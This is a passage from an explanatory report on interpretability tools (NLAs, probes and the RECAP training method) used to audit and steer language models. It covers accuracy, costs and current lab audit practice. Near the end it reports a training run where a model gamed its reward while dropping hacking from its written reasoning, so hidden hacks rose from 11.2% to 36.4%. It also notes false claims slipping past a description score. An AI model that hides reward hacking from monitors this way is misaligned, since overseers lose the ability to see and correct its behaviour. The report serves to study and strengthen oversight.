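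In the small story models, new probes could read the chosen facts perfectly. New NLAs almost always stated those facts correctly, and the private codes disappeared in all five runs. The results on Pythia-160M, the small model pretrained on ordinary text, were more mixed. These are the figures for 64 chosen words:

| Measure | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| How often a new probe ranks a passage with the word above one without it | 77–80% | 97–99% |
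| Words stated by a new NLA that are in the passage | 6% | 44% |
| Chosen words in the passage that the NLA states | 7% | 29% |

The activations contained the information, but the NLA's descriptions included only part of it. A probe that found the same share of the chosen words would have been right about 80% of the time. Larger ARs, a direct reward for truth and several other changes did not close this gap. A reviewer of a RECAP-trained model should therefore trust the probe over the description.

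The probe can also check descriptions. In a test on one of the story models, RECAP increased the share of claims about chosen facts that a probe could verify, from 37% to 100%. Dingeto found that someone can add false claims to a description while keeping its reconstruction score high. On the RECAP-trained Pythia model, a probe detected false claims that the score missed.

For 64 words, RECAP raised the prediction error by 0.010 nats, which lowers the average probability of the correct next token by about 1%. This increase was not distinguishable from zero. For 512 words, the error rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowers that probability by about 13 to 18%. That would be a serious loss, though a larger model might have more room for the extra information.

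RECAP could help an overseer check an edit. If a developer had trained a model to keep a certain fact readable, a probe could show whether steering changed it in the direction that the text describes. Several limits make this less useful than it sounds:

- The developer has to choose the facts in advance, and the training needs correct labels for them. Whether a word appears in a text is easy to label, but whether a model suspects a test is not.
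- Developers can't add RECAP without further training. The effect fades within a few hundred steps of later fine-tuning unless they keep the predictors running, although using them intermittently works at about a tenth of the computing cost.
- The model may store a fact without using it. When Dingeto replaced the activation that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour hardly changed. A probe could therefore confirm that an edit changed the fact when the edit had no useful effect.

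### Costs

Describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens, at about 500 tokens per description. Editing takes far fewer, since the reward experiment used 50 descriptions, or about 25,000 tokens. Adding the finished vector while a model runs takes almost no extra compute.

Training takes more compute up front. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 processors each, or 576 processor-hours. Each additional layer requires another NLA, and the independent AR must be trained separately. Developers may be able to reuse an NLA on later versions of the same model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually trained theirs on early versions and found that they transferred well, but did not study this carefully.

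Checking edits properly could take more work than writing them. Vitenko's MATH-500 test used 2,000 solutions for each method. Repeating it with no steering, the edit, five paraphrases, three random vectors and an unrelated edit would take 22,000 solutions, or about 120 million tokens at the unsteered average length. This would be feasible for a developer testing a direction that a model will use many times, but impractical for an overseer who writes a new edit for each conversation. Auditing is therefore most realistic for a small library of tested edits.

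### What laboratories do now

The published accounts of current use are about reading descriptions and come mainly from Anthropic. Bazzani and Mossing write that researchers commonly use NLAs in audits before a model's release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, descriptions helped researchers find cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and plan to use them in future audits to check for unspoken awareness of testing. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 lists several other tools used in the model's alignment assessment, including Activation Oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features.

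None of these accounts describes a developer using edited descriptions to control a released model. The published edits are research experiments. In current audits, a false description might mislead an investigator, but other evidence can correct the mistake. A deployed edit based on a false description could change the model's behaviour for every user before anyone noticed.

### The risk of training against a readout

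A developer who keeps finding the same unwanted content in descriptions of a model's activations may want to train it away by penalizing the model whenever the AV mentions it. This training might remove the content from the activations, or it might make the content harder for the AV to read. The descriptions alone would not show which had happened.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example of this problem with written reasoning. In a small training run, not part of any production model, the reward put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend, became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention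 in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

Descriptions might be harder to distort because the target model doesn't write them, but training can change the activations that the AV reads. Dingeto trained the story models to move their activations closer to their own reconstructions, which a developer might do to make the descriptions more accurate. Facts that probes could previously read disappeared from the activations, and even newly fitted probes could not recover them. The models predicted text as well as before, so a developer who watched only ordinary performance would not have noticed the loss.

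RECAP avoids this failure because its training targets are facts about the text, not the output of an AV or AR. Editing a description while a model runs does not train the model, so it creates no pressure to hide anything. That pressure could arise if developers used the descriptions to select which steered outputs to train on. An audit record should therefore state whether anyone has used the descriptions to train the model, directly or by selecting its training data.
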